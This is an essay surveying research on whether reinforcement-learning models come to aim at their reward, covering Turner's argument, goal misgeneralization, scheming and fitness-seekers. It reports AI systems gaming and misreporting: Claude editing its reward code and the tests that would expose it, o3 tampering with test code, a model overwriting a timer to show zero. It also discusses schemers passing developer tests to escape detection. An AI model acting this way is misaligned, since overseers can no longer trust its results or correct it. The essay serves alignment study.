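Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Turner suggests calling the button's effect a "cognition-updater" instead of a "reward", because "reward" makes people assume the robot must like it. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about trash, bins and arm movements. The update adjusts those computations, for instance by strengthening a tendency to grab whatever looks like trash in the centre of the camera's view. Turner thinks training most easily changes a network by modifying computations it already performs. Similarly, someone who already runs from wolves can learn from one frightening encounter with a bear to run from all large furry animals.

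Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the same reasoning would rule out things training plainly does. GPT-3, an early large language model, can't have started out thinking about what words mean, but training led it to do so. Training could presumably produce thoughts about reward too.

Turner replied that training does create new computations, but that these depend on what the network has to distinguish. A network learning to solve mazes must turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, so it has to represent exits and walls. It doesn't similarly need to represent the memory location that stores the reward.

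This reply works for a maze, where knowing the way to the exit is enough to earn the reward. It works less well for a coding task with faulty tests, where a network that represented the tests would score higher than one that represented only the task. Turner has also weakened the premise. His essay originally said that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers. He replaced this with a passage saying that a network could link a prediction that pizza will be rewarding to the movements for eating it, and so form a new motive. He calls this "only one possible direction", so an aim at reward is less likely but not ruled out.

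### Premise 2: Early computations concern the task

Turner sees no reason to suppose that the robot would think, early on, "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then grab it". He compares this to supposing that a robot working in a blue room would think, "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab it", which he also sees no reason to consider.

The comparison isn't quite fair. Thinking about the wall's colour can't help the robot choose, because the wall is blue whether or not the robot puts the trash away, but reward depends on what the robot does. Turner's point holds for a network that has no concept of reward, because the network would have to form the concept before it could use it.

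Early aims also matter only if they last. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they do, using small networks that learned to find an object in a maze. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents learned to find one object each. Another 96 learned to find one object and then trained on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. The researchers then tested every agent in new mazes with two objects at a time, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

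The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents still valued the colour or shape of their first object after the second stage, even if the second object lacked it. When both objects were crosses, agents came to value crosses more, and they came to value the second object's colour much less than they would have if the two objects had had nothing in common.

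So aims learned early can persist and hold back later ones, as Turner's account requires. But the second stage gave the agents new aims alongside the old ones. A network that began by caring about its task might also come to care about reward, and an experiment with coloured shapes can't show which aim would prevail.

### Premise 3: Selecting for reward selects for what accompanies it

Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects, and getting reward. Turner concludes that wanting reward gives an agent no advantage over wanting to reach the goal.

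In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent kept going right, although only the coin had ever earned it a reward. It could still get past enemies and obstacles, but it was using that skill for something other than collecting coins. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

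During training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. The researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The system's critic had made a different error: it had learned to predict high reward at the wall where the coin used to be. In 950 images from the game, its predictions of reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

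An agent can confuse two things even when they are imperfectly correlated. In another of the team's games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers instead provided two keys for every chest, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed what it had already collected.

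Later researchers have confirmed the CoinRun result and found ways to prevent it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and pits. Their proprietary method, from the company Aligned AI, raised the success rate to 71.70% after a person had chosen between two possible goals. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, prevented the problem just by making the training more varied. Once the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

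These fixes are relevant to Christiano's objection to the premise, which was that reward and the task almost never match perfectly. If people rate an AI's answers, for example, it can nearly always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the raters will like. Training would then favour aiming at the rating over aiming at the task. Steve Byrnes replied that training methods are often biased towards some kinds of network, and that this bias could outweigh a slightly higher reward.

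The CoinRun experiment supports Christiano's view. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, so even rare disagreements between two goals can determine which one an agent learns. A faulty test in one out of fifty programming tasks would be just as common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly proves that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. The paper also proves that an agent can avoid the problem if its training minimizes its worst-case shortfall from the best possible result, instead of maximizing its average reward.

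A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits Byrnes's reply better. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within an area around the corner, going to the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese, but the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

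None of these agents could aim at reward itself, because they saw only the picture on the screen and had read nothing about training. The experiments show that rewarding one goal can produce an agent that pursues another, but they didn't test how a network would behave if it understood that someone was scoring it.

### Premise 4: A system with other aims will protect them

Suppose the trash robot becomes clever enough to understand its own training. It realizes that if it pressed the button itself, the resulting update would make it press the button again. If it wants clean rooms, it can foresee that after a few such updates it would spend its time pressing the button instead of picking up trash. Turner therefore expects it not to press the button, and he thinks a robot with most other aims would make the same decision.

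He gives a more precise example in the comments. An agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it found, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry that would give a reward of 100. If the agent cares about raspberries and understands that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries, it will stay out of the maze, so the larger reward is never used to update it.

One commenter found this combination of abilities strange, arguing that an agent that can predict the update can also predict the reward, so a program that plans ahead should go for the blueberry. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, would do so, but didn't run the experiment. Another reader defended Turner by pointing out that planners choose according to learned values, which may favor raspberries. The planner's choice then depends on what it has learned to value, as it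 did for a planner that could edit its grader.

A different objection is that an agent that wants to protect its aims would do the opposite. *Risks from Learned Optimization* implies that an agent that likes raspberries would take the blueberry on purpose, because a high reward would stop training from changing it. Byrnes suggested that the two predictions concern different kinds of learning. If updates come at the end of an episode and strengthen or weaken the agent's behaviour as a whole, a high score helps preserve whatever aims it had. If the agent learns continually from each experience, as a person does, taking the blueberry could change its aims, much as an addictive drug would.

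GRPO is closer to the first kind, so a language model that understood GRPO and wanted to keep its aims would have a reason to score well. The model would be seeking reward only instrumentally, but the premise would no longer be a reason to expect it to ignore its grader.

### Premise 5: Real agents don't explore everything

If a robot never presses its button, the reward it missed can't affect its updates, just as the reward for action C couldn't affect the small network that never tried it. Turner gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which would presumably never find an enormous reward that required a precise sequence of 300 actions.

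Christiano didn't think exploration could support so much of the argument. An agent that never finds the button won't learn to press it, he argued, but it can still learn the difference between reward and the task from what it does try, unless the two match perfectly there. He called a perfect match "an extremely strong condition". Turner replied that an agent forced to try the button would come to want it, but that his claim rested mainly on limited exploration and on agents influencing their own updates.

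Turner and Christiano were partly thinking of different situations. A model learning to sort dates may never try to overwrite the grader's files, and then the premise applies. But it will often make ordinary mistakes and write code that fails on dates the tests don't cover. Each time such code passes, the model earns a reward for something other than the task, and it does so without exploring anything unusual. Christiano conceded that Turner's view would be more plausible if reward and the task diverged only when an AI seized control of the reward.

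### What the comparison with evolution proves

Turner's best-known argument is that training can select networks that get a lot of reward without producing a network that aims at reward. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they pass on through their own offspring or their relatives. If being selected for something made organisms aim at it, people would aim at genetic fitness, but they generally don't.

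Humans don't aim to maximize their genetic fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether you would want to be killed and replaced with something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept this offer. The essay also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children no longer had genomes.

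One counterexample is enough to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an organism or a network that aims at it. Anyone who expects trained networks to aim at reward therefore needs a further argument. But the comparison doesn't show that trained networks won't aim at reward. Turner makes the same point, writing that the selection argument would be too weak even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward optimizers.

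The comparison also doesn't show how likely such a network is. For almost all of human evolution, nobody had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who aimed at it. A language model, however, is trained on text about reward before its first episode of reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues offer another explanation of why people don't aim at fitness, and it applies better to networks. Food and love are easier to pursue than a large number of descendants, and people can get them sooner. Training might also favour easier, more immediate aims in networks, but for a coding model, passing the tests may be no harder to aim at than writing code that does what the user wants.

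*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws a more optimistic lesson from the same history. Human intelligence enormously increased our genetic fitness. If intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, the essay argues, we should find traces of them, such as ruined cities built by extinct elephants. This is compatible with Turner's point, because people can leave many descendants by wanting food, sex and children. The essay's argument is about how well evolution's results match what it selected for, and it doesn't establish what people want.

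Turner also argues by analogy with the human brain, which learns partly from its own reward signals, though most people don't make those signals their main goal. Christiano considered this weak evidence, because many things besides learning from reward shape the brain. He doubted, for example, that such learning could fully explain why people fear death or want their children to succeed. He also thought that evolution had given people a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it.

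Byrnes defended the comparison with the brain, arguing that any working reinforcement learning program has other parts, including some that learn to predict the world without using reward, and we still call it a reinforcement learner. But he preferred to say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, where Turner had said it "won't". The evidence from evolution and the brain supports only the weaker claim.

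### Tampering with the reward

Language models provide a more direct test, because they can read and edit the code that scores them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Early tasks let it earn reward by flattering users, and later ones let it alter a checklist that recorded whether it had finished its work. The researchers then gave it a task in which it could edit a copy of its own reward code, which they had never rewarded it for doing.

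Turner cites this experiment as support, reporting that Claude modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 out of 32,768. In seven of those 45, the model also edited tests that could have exposed the change, which may be close to what Turner was counting. Tampering was rare either way, at about one trial in 4,100 by Turner's count and one in 730 by the paper's.

He concludes that the model didn't care to tamper, as he had predicted. The low rate is evidence that a high reward was not the model's main aim, since it had the chance to tamper. But another result in the paper fits his conclusion less well. A version of the model that had trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Practice at smaller kinds of cheating seems to have made the model slightly more willing to change its reward, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

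Models have since become more capable and have interfered with their tests in ordinary use. Readers of Turner's *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) gave two examples. In one, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes tampered with testing code. In the other, a model that was supposed to speed up a function overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero.

Turner regards almost everything developers had seen by then as specification gaming. One reader agreed that o3 probably wouldn't seize its reward signal if it could, but thought it did want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended. The 2026 experiments that changed what models believed about their graders are better suited to establishing a motive than either of these cases, which do not establish one.

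### The premise Turner withdrew

In the same post, dated 19 December 2025, Turner gave up the premise about early training. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to start early to become a system's main aim, and that early on the system wouldn't know about reward. People fit this pattern, because they come to value friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models learn about reward in pretraining, so some of their first attempts at a task may already include thoughts about it, and updates can strengthen those thoughts.

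Turner explains that in 2022 he was mostly imagining a robot with a reward button and didn't yet understand language models well. He acknowledged in the original essay that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining. The claim that updates build on existing computations favours his conclusion only if the model doesn't already reason about graders. If it does, the same mechanism can turn that reasoning into a lasting aim.

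He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two further reasons. Pretraining may teach a model that smart AIs always try to get reward, and the model may then do the same because it sees itself as a smart AI. Developers could also probably produce a reward optimizer on purpose, by telling or training a model to prioritize reward.

Turner still makes three claims:

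- Reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at.
- In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal.

The first claim is correct and follows from the update rule alone. The second is partly about terminology. A researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* replied to the original essay that they too understood reward as something that reinforces computations, and simply called it an objective. Only the third is a forecast, and Turner's 70% test applies to it. The test requires a system to choose reward over the task 70% of the time, without instructions or demonstrations to do so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, so finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count. The evidence must be a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report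 from a major laboratory or a credible replication.

His second prediction is harder to refute. It fails only if the first one fails and there is also evidence that the model wasn't imitating what it had read about AI. Any one of three findings would provide that evidence. Researchers could reproduce the result in a model whose pretraining included no text about AI. They could show that the result persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs. Or a credible analysis could trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

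The model in Denison's experiment fell far short of 70%, but the overwritten timer shows how hard it could be to apply the condition about influencing the reward signal. One reader suggested that overwriting the timer was closer to Turner's idea of tampering than to specification gaming. Another disagreed because a timer, like a camera, supplies information to the reward function and isn't part of it. But a false reading also deceives the process that assigns the reward, and Turner's wording counts such deception. If a model did this reliably in many kinds of task, people could agree on every fact about its behaviour and still disagree about whether Turner's prediction had failed.

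## The argument that training favours networks that aim at reward

Someone can accept that reward works as reinforcement and still expect trained networks to aim at it. If updates strengthen whatever led to a high score, and thinking about the grader leads to high scores, then updates will strengthen thinking about the grader. This argument relies on an added claim about which ways of thinking lead to the highest scores, so it avoids the invalid inference from what training selects for to what a network wants.

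Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, made an early version of the argument in 2022. Cotra called a model's understanding of its own training "situational awareness", and called using that understanding to score well "playing the training game". Careless raters sometimes reward an answer that only looks good, so a model that plays the training game can score higher than an honest one.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) adopted both terms and distinguished models that play the game for the reward itself from "schemers", which play it to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people and understands its own training. This estimate excludes models that want reward for its own sake.

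### From a single action to lasting influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, generalises the argument. The essay is about "cognitive patterns", which are any computations in a network that affect its behaviour. These can be as small as a habit of closing every bracket or as broad as choosing whatever the grader will like. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

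Some patterns favour whichever actions the model predicts will lead to a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris call these patterns "motivations" and name them after the result, as in "reward-seeker". They use the word only to predict behaviour and don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a motive.

They draw the selection process for a coding agent as a graph of causes and effects. The agent's actions determine how many tests its code passes and how highly a reward model (a second network that rates answers) scores it, and the reward is the sum of these two numbers. The reward determines the update, which determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have once people are using the model. That influence can have further effects, such as giving the model more power to pursue a long-term goal.

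A motivation can aim at any point in this graph. Suppose the agent has to write a function that sorts dates. Each of ten tests is worth one point, but one test is faulty and expects the wrong order. A reward model can add up to one more point, and it gives higher scores to code with confident comments. An agent that only wants to sort the dates correctly passes nine tests and gets 0.8 from the reward model, for a total of 9.8. An agent that also satisfies the faulty test and adds the comments gets 11.

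| What the agent aims at | Reward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 11 | This is the most it can get |
| Power in the long term | 11 | A high score preserves its influence until people start using it |
| Passing every test and writing code that looks good | 11 | These two drives cover everything the grader scores |
| Correctly sorted dates | 9.8 | It fails the faulty test and doesn't try to impress the reward model |

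If these four answers form a GRPO group, the average reward is 10.7. Each answer that scored 11 gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the correct code gets −1.73. So the update strengthens three very different motivations equally and weakens the one the developers intended.

Aiming at something that merely accompanies reward can also work, but only under some conditions. An agent might want a high number in the log file where the system records its reward. If the only way to raise that number is to pass more tests, the agent will earn a lot of reward. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edits will earn it no reward and so no influence.

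Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that an update might change a model's beliefs instead of its aims. After losing reward for refusing to satisfy a faulty test, an agent that wants to help might conclude that the developers want it to satisfy faulty tests. It would then also score 11, but it would presumably stop satisfying faulty tests if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this.

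### Reward-seekers and their neighbours

Mallen and Shlegeris call a model a "fitness-seeker" if it aims at having influence later, or at something that leads almost directly to that influence. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a sequel to the essay, describes other kinds that are about as plausible.

One kind of network aims only at the reward that follows its current action, not at the reward for the whole episode. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so in training this kind would act exactly like a reward-seeker. It might be safer, because taking control of anything important would take many coordinated actions.

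Another kind of model wants to keep its influence even if that means getting less reward. Developers could try to tell the two apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believed them would accept, even though the developers would probably retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker would decline because accepting would expose it.

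Redwood Research sees no particular reason to expect models to seek reward rather than one of these neighbouring goals. The selection argument, if it succeeds, therefore supports a slightly vaguer conclusion than the pursuit picture, namely that a network may come to aim at something closely connected with being selected, which might or might not be the reward.

### Why reward-seeking might beat its rivals

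Several motivations can score equally well, so the argument needs another reason to expect reward-seeking. The main reason is that reward-seeking is useful on every kind of task. A habit of padding dates with zeros helps only with dates, but working out what the grader will reward also helps with essays and chess puzzles, so updates on all these tasks can strengthen it. It is especially useful on an unfamiliar task, where a model has no suitable habits but may be able to guess how the grader will score its answer.

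Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining, where language models learn general patterns as well as memorizing passages. A reader replied that larger models also memorize more passages word for word. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that developers might use only a few kinds of grader, in which case a model could do well with a separate drive for each, and the bundle in the table needs only two drives.

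Evidence about models in use fits either possibility. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially increases specification gaming. But the researchers didn't have access to the companies' training tasks, so they couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from particular tricks that training had strengthened and how much from a general style of reasoning.

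Being useful everywhere also doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic helps on many tasks too. The essay's writer agreed, and guessed that the same is true of most abstract reasoning skills developers want. Working out what the user wants also helps on many tasks, and is closer to what developers intend. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage over working out what the user wants only when the grader and the user want different things, as with the faulty test.

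Language models, unlike Turner's robot, already have the concept of reward from pretraining, which is a further reason to expect them to seek it. But their pretraining data also contains a great deal about honesty and helpfulness. Carlsmith argues that any capable model will need detailed concepts of both reward and human values, whichever it aims at, so neither aim saves it much learning. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers can give the intended motivations a head start by describing them explicitly to the model.

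Reward-seeking may be simpler than scheming, because a schemer has to work out that a high score serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether something else would serve it better. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage schemers gain from having simpler goals. Redwood Research suggests that the extra reasoning might also disappear. If scoring well is always the best strategy in training, the model never uses the part of its reasoning that determines when to stop trying to score well, and it could end up wanting to score well for its own sake.

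The same consideration counts against reward-seeking when the alternative is a habit. A model that has learned how to sort dates can start writing immediately, while a reward-seeker first has to think about the tests. The extra thinking makes little difference if the model will reason at length anyway, but it matters if developers penalize long answers. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that speed may favour narrow habits, though a reward-seeker could use habits for routine work and think about the grader only when something unusual came up.

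The counting argument for scheming is that nearly all of the vast number of long-term goals a model could have would give it a reason to score well, while only a few goals would make it a reward-seeker. One commenter objected that the number of possible goals is irrelevant unless we know which of them networks tend to learn. I think this is right, since training finds a good sorting function even though there are vastly more useless ones.

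### A toy model of varied training

*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, tries to work out when these advantages would be large enough. It divides a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and describes training with a few quantities:

- The prior probability is how often the model reasons about reward before reinforcement learning starts.
- The skill gap is how much more reward it earns, on average, when it reasons this way than when it doesn't.
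- Learnability is how quickly each way of answering improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much training on one kind of task changes what the model does on another.

If the model seeks reward in a share *p* of its answers, the expected reward on a task is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where *s* is the average reward of the reward-seeking answers and *l* is that of the ordinary ones. The skill gap is *s* − *l*. Training can increase *R* by changing *p*, or by improving either skill.

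On a single kind of task, training can favour reward-seeking over the ordinary skill in two ways. Reward-seeking may start with a higher average reward, provided that the ordinary skill doesn't catch up too soon, or it may start level and improve faster. One commenter suggested that it could improve faster because a model that thinks explicitly about reward may try better strategies and apply what it learns elsewhere, but also thought it quite plausible that narrower drives make the best strategies easier to find.

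A worked example shows how the race goes. Suppose the model seeks reward in 1% of its answers. These succeed 80% of the time, and its ordinary answers succeed 50% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, the 80% stays fixed. As in the network with two actions, a score underlies each probability, and the average update changes each score in proportion to its effect on *R*. The score for seeking reward starts rising at a rate of

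$$p(1-p)(s-l) = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.3 \approx 0.003$$

and the score behind the ordinary skill starts rising at a rate of

$$(1-p)\,l(1-l) = 0.99 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.25$$

The ordinary skill therefore improves about 80 times as fast, mainly because the model practises it in 99% of its answers. By the time ordinary answers also succeed 80% of the time, the model still seeks reward in only about 1% of its answers, and it no longer gains by doing so.

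Now suppose the model trains on 200 kinds of task at once. Learning to sort dates doesn't help it with the other tasks, but each update that makes it think more about the grader affects its answers on every task. The score for seeking reward now rises 200 times as fast, at 0.59, while each ordinary skill still improves at 0.25. By the time its ordinary answers succeed 63% of the time, the model is seeking reward in half its answers, and soon in nearly all of them.

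With these numbers, the model needs about 120 kinds of task to reach the halfway point before the ordinary skill catches up. If it starts by seeking reward a tenth as often, in only 0.1% of its answers, it needs about ten times as many kinds of task, or about 1,200.

This kind of relationship is the essay's main finding. The "critical diversity", the writer's term for the number of tasks at which reward-seeking takes over, forms roughly a straight line when plotted against the prior probability on logarithmic scales. The writer found the same pattern in simulations of up to 10,000 tasks that varied in difficulty and similarity. The exact numbers of tasks mean little, because the writer rescaled the simulations so that reward-seeking would take over within the range simulated.

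The result in this example also depends on reward-seeking transferring to other tasks better than ordinary skills do. If both transferred equally well, both rates would be 200 times as high, and the model would again seek reward in about 1% of its answers when the gap closed. This is why the comment about arithmetic matters. In the simulations, where tasks differed, variety favoured reward-seeking even with equal transfer, presumably because reward-seeking could spread from the few tasks where the model already did it. But it still had to earn more on average than ordinary reasoning.

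The writer lists several of the toy model's assumptions as unrealistic. The toy model adds up the transfer from different tasks as if each contributed separately, treats reward-seeking as either present or absent in an answer, and assumes that getting better at ordinary answers doesn't improve the reward-seeking ones. But a network that has worked out what the tests check still has to write the code, so it can use skills learned from ordinary answers. The writer thinks that accounting for these shared skills would make it easier for training to favour reward-seeking.

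A commenter objected that the toy model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking relies on ordinary skills for nearly everything, a network might do better by just improving those skills. But if reward-seeking works well everywhere by itself, one general skill could be easier to learn than hundreds of narrow ones. Including learning difficulty in the model could therefore change the result in either direction.

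The essay proposes testing these claims on language models. Researchers would train a model to reason about reward occasionally, give it tasks on which such reasoning helps, and measure whether the reasoning spreads as predicted. Højmark and colleagues have since followed reward-seeking through one real training run, but they did not set in advance how often the model reasoned about reward or how much that reasoning helped.

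There is already some evidence that an equation of this form can describe the training of large models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from two measurements made before reinforcement learning starts:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and *L* is its log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The advantage *g* is how far the behaviour's rewards are above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. The constant κη sets the speed of learning, and the researchers estimated it from a single run. As in the toy model, π grows slowly when the behaviour is rare, and it rises or falls depending on whether the behaviour earns more or less than the alternatives.

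Reflection AI used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would increase over 318 training runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best result the model could reach in repeated attempts. The equation for behaviours also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink after the team changed the reward. The team then used such forecasts to remove habits like unnecessary formatting. A grader can see these behaviours in an answer, but two different motivations may produce answers that look the same.

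### What happens when the scores are equal

If reward-seeking and helpfulness earn exactly the same reward, the outcome depends on how common each was at the start. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved this for an idealized network that mixes several fixed ways of behaving. Any that earns less than the best eventually disappears. Of those that earn the most, the one that was most common at the start keeps increasing its lead over the others.

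For example, suppose that 60% of a model's early attempts fail, 30% succeed because the model is trying to help the user, and 10% succeed because it is trying to satisfy the grader. Both kinds of success have the same advantage, but the helpful kind is three times as common, so the average update strengthens helpfulness three times as much.

By the time only 5% of attempts fail, helpfulness accounts for 87% of all attempts and trying to satisfy the grader for 8%. Reward-seeking has become rarer, even though it earned full reward every time. If the starting shares had been reversed, it would have ended up at 87%.

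As long as some attempts fail, both kinds of successful attempt receive more reward than average, so the model's updates strengthen both. Once every attempt succeeds, neither kind has an advantage and the mixture stops changing. This is consistent with Reflection AI's finding that a behaviour with no advantage stays as common as it was.

Barzdukas and colleagues also showed selection between ways of behaving in real language models. They trained the small model Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions, written in the voices of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model behaved like each character about half the time.

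The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions labelled A. It learned to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training selected the Alice character for its success on A, and the model also acquired that character's refusals on B, although the reward didn't depend on names or B questions. The characters are artificial, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this.

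A starting disposition can also matter when scores are unequal, because real training uses a limited number of samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a model that had to learn when to give up on a key that usually worked and use a hammer instead. When the model rarely tried switching, training cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the updates kept strengthening the key.

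Something similar may have kept current models from learning tricks that would have earned them more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many models finish training without ever trying certain forms of specification gaming. A model might also try a crude trick early on, lose reward for it, and never discover a subtler version that works. They accept that their approach won't be much use for predicting a model's motivations if early accidents of this kind largely determine what it learns.

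This makes the earlier stages of training important for reward-seeking. Geodesic therefore studies the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning begins. In its simulations, a starting mixture that would lead to honest work on average still sometimes led to cheating, because a few early samples happened to contain the trick.

### Testing by developers and reflection by the model

Which models people end up using depends on testing as well as reward. Developers test a model before releasing it, and retrain or discard it if they dislike what they find. When Mallen and Shlegeris account for this, a pure reward-seeker no longer does as well as possible, since it would fail an honest test, while an influence-seeker or a schemer would try to pass. Repeatedly removing the models that fail could therefore leave models whose motivations are harder to detect.

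Developers can also make the intended motivation score better. In the example with ten tests, they could fix the faulty test. They could instead tell the agent during training to satisfy every test, even one that looks wrong, and to write comments that the reward model scores highly. An agent that simply follows instructions would then also earn 11, and training would not favour a reward-seeker over it. Researchers call this change to the instructions "inoculation prompting".

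A sufficiently capable model might also change its own aims by thinking about them. Commenting on the essay, Oliver Habryka predicted that reflection would be one of the main influences on powerful AIs' motivations, and noted that the selection model leaves it out. Another reader thought that a model with a clear idea of what it should be like might regard reward as an attack. This reader argued that people would be horrified if someone could alter their habits of thought without their knowledge.

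Reflection could also lead a model to aim at reward, if it noticed that its separate habits all tended to raise its score and decided that a high score was what it had wanted all along. We can't tell from the equations which of these would happen. They describe how updates strengthen ways of thinking that a model already has, and a model that reflects may adopt an aim for reasons that no grader has scored.

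## Measuring whether language models follow what their grader rewards

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that cares about the task will write the same code when asked to sort dates. Testing more tasks won't reveal the difference if the grader rewards what the developers want on those too. To tell the two models apart, researchers need a case where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want, and they need to know what the model believes about both.

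The simplest way to create such a case is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that models often recognize this as a test. One model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice. Another thought the stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. A reward-seeker that recognizes a test may therefore give the same answer as a model that cares about users. The researchers also wanted models to believe some odd claims that a model would probably not believe if it read them in a prompt, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop. They decided to change the models' beliefs through training instead.

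### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Their method is called synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, internal memos, textbooks and other documents that all take the same false claim for granted. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining, and it comes to treat the claim as true. According to earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, models continue to treat such claims as true under hostile questioning and apply them to related tasks.

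The beliefs concerned three style choices in Python programming: whether to build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch an error and carry on or stop at once. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to change its style except to suit someone else's preference.

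In one invented screencast, code that consistently uses comprehensions passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. In an invented training manual, European aviation regulators require for-loops. The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers. They leave out how AI models behave, because a model might copy behaviour it had read about. Each party's preference on each choice had its own set of about 4,600 documents, or roughly ten million tokens.

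### Why one belief was not enough

Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility "belief transfer", and it spoiled their first experiments. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach it that a European regulation favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and it switched to comprehensions. Models trained to please other parties also switched, by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the experiments couldn't show whom a model was trying to please.

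The solution was to teach two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and calculate

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *f* is one style, such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* is its opposite. *G* is the grader, *D* is the rival party, and *R* is the share of answers written in style *f*. The first term comes from the copy that thinks the grader prefers *f*, and the second from the copy that thinks the grader prefers ¬*f*. The table uses invented numbers to show what three kinds of model would do.

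| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
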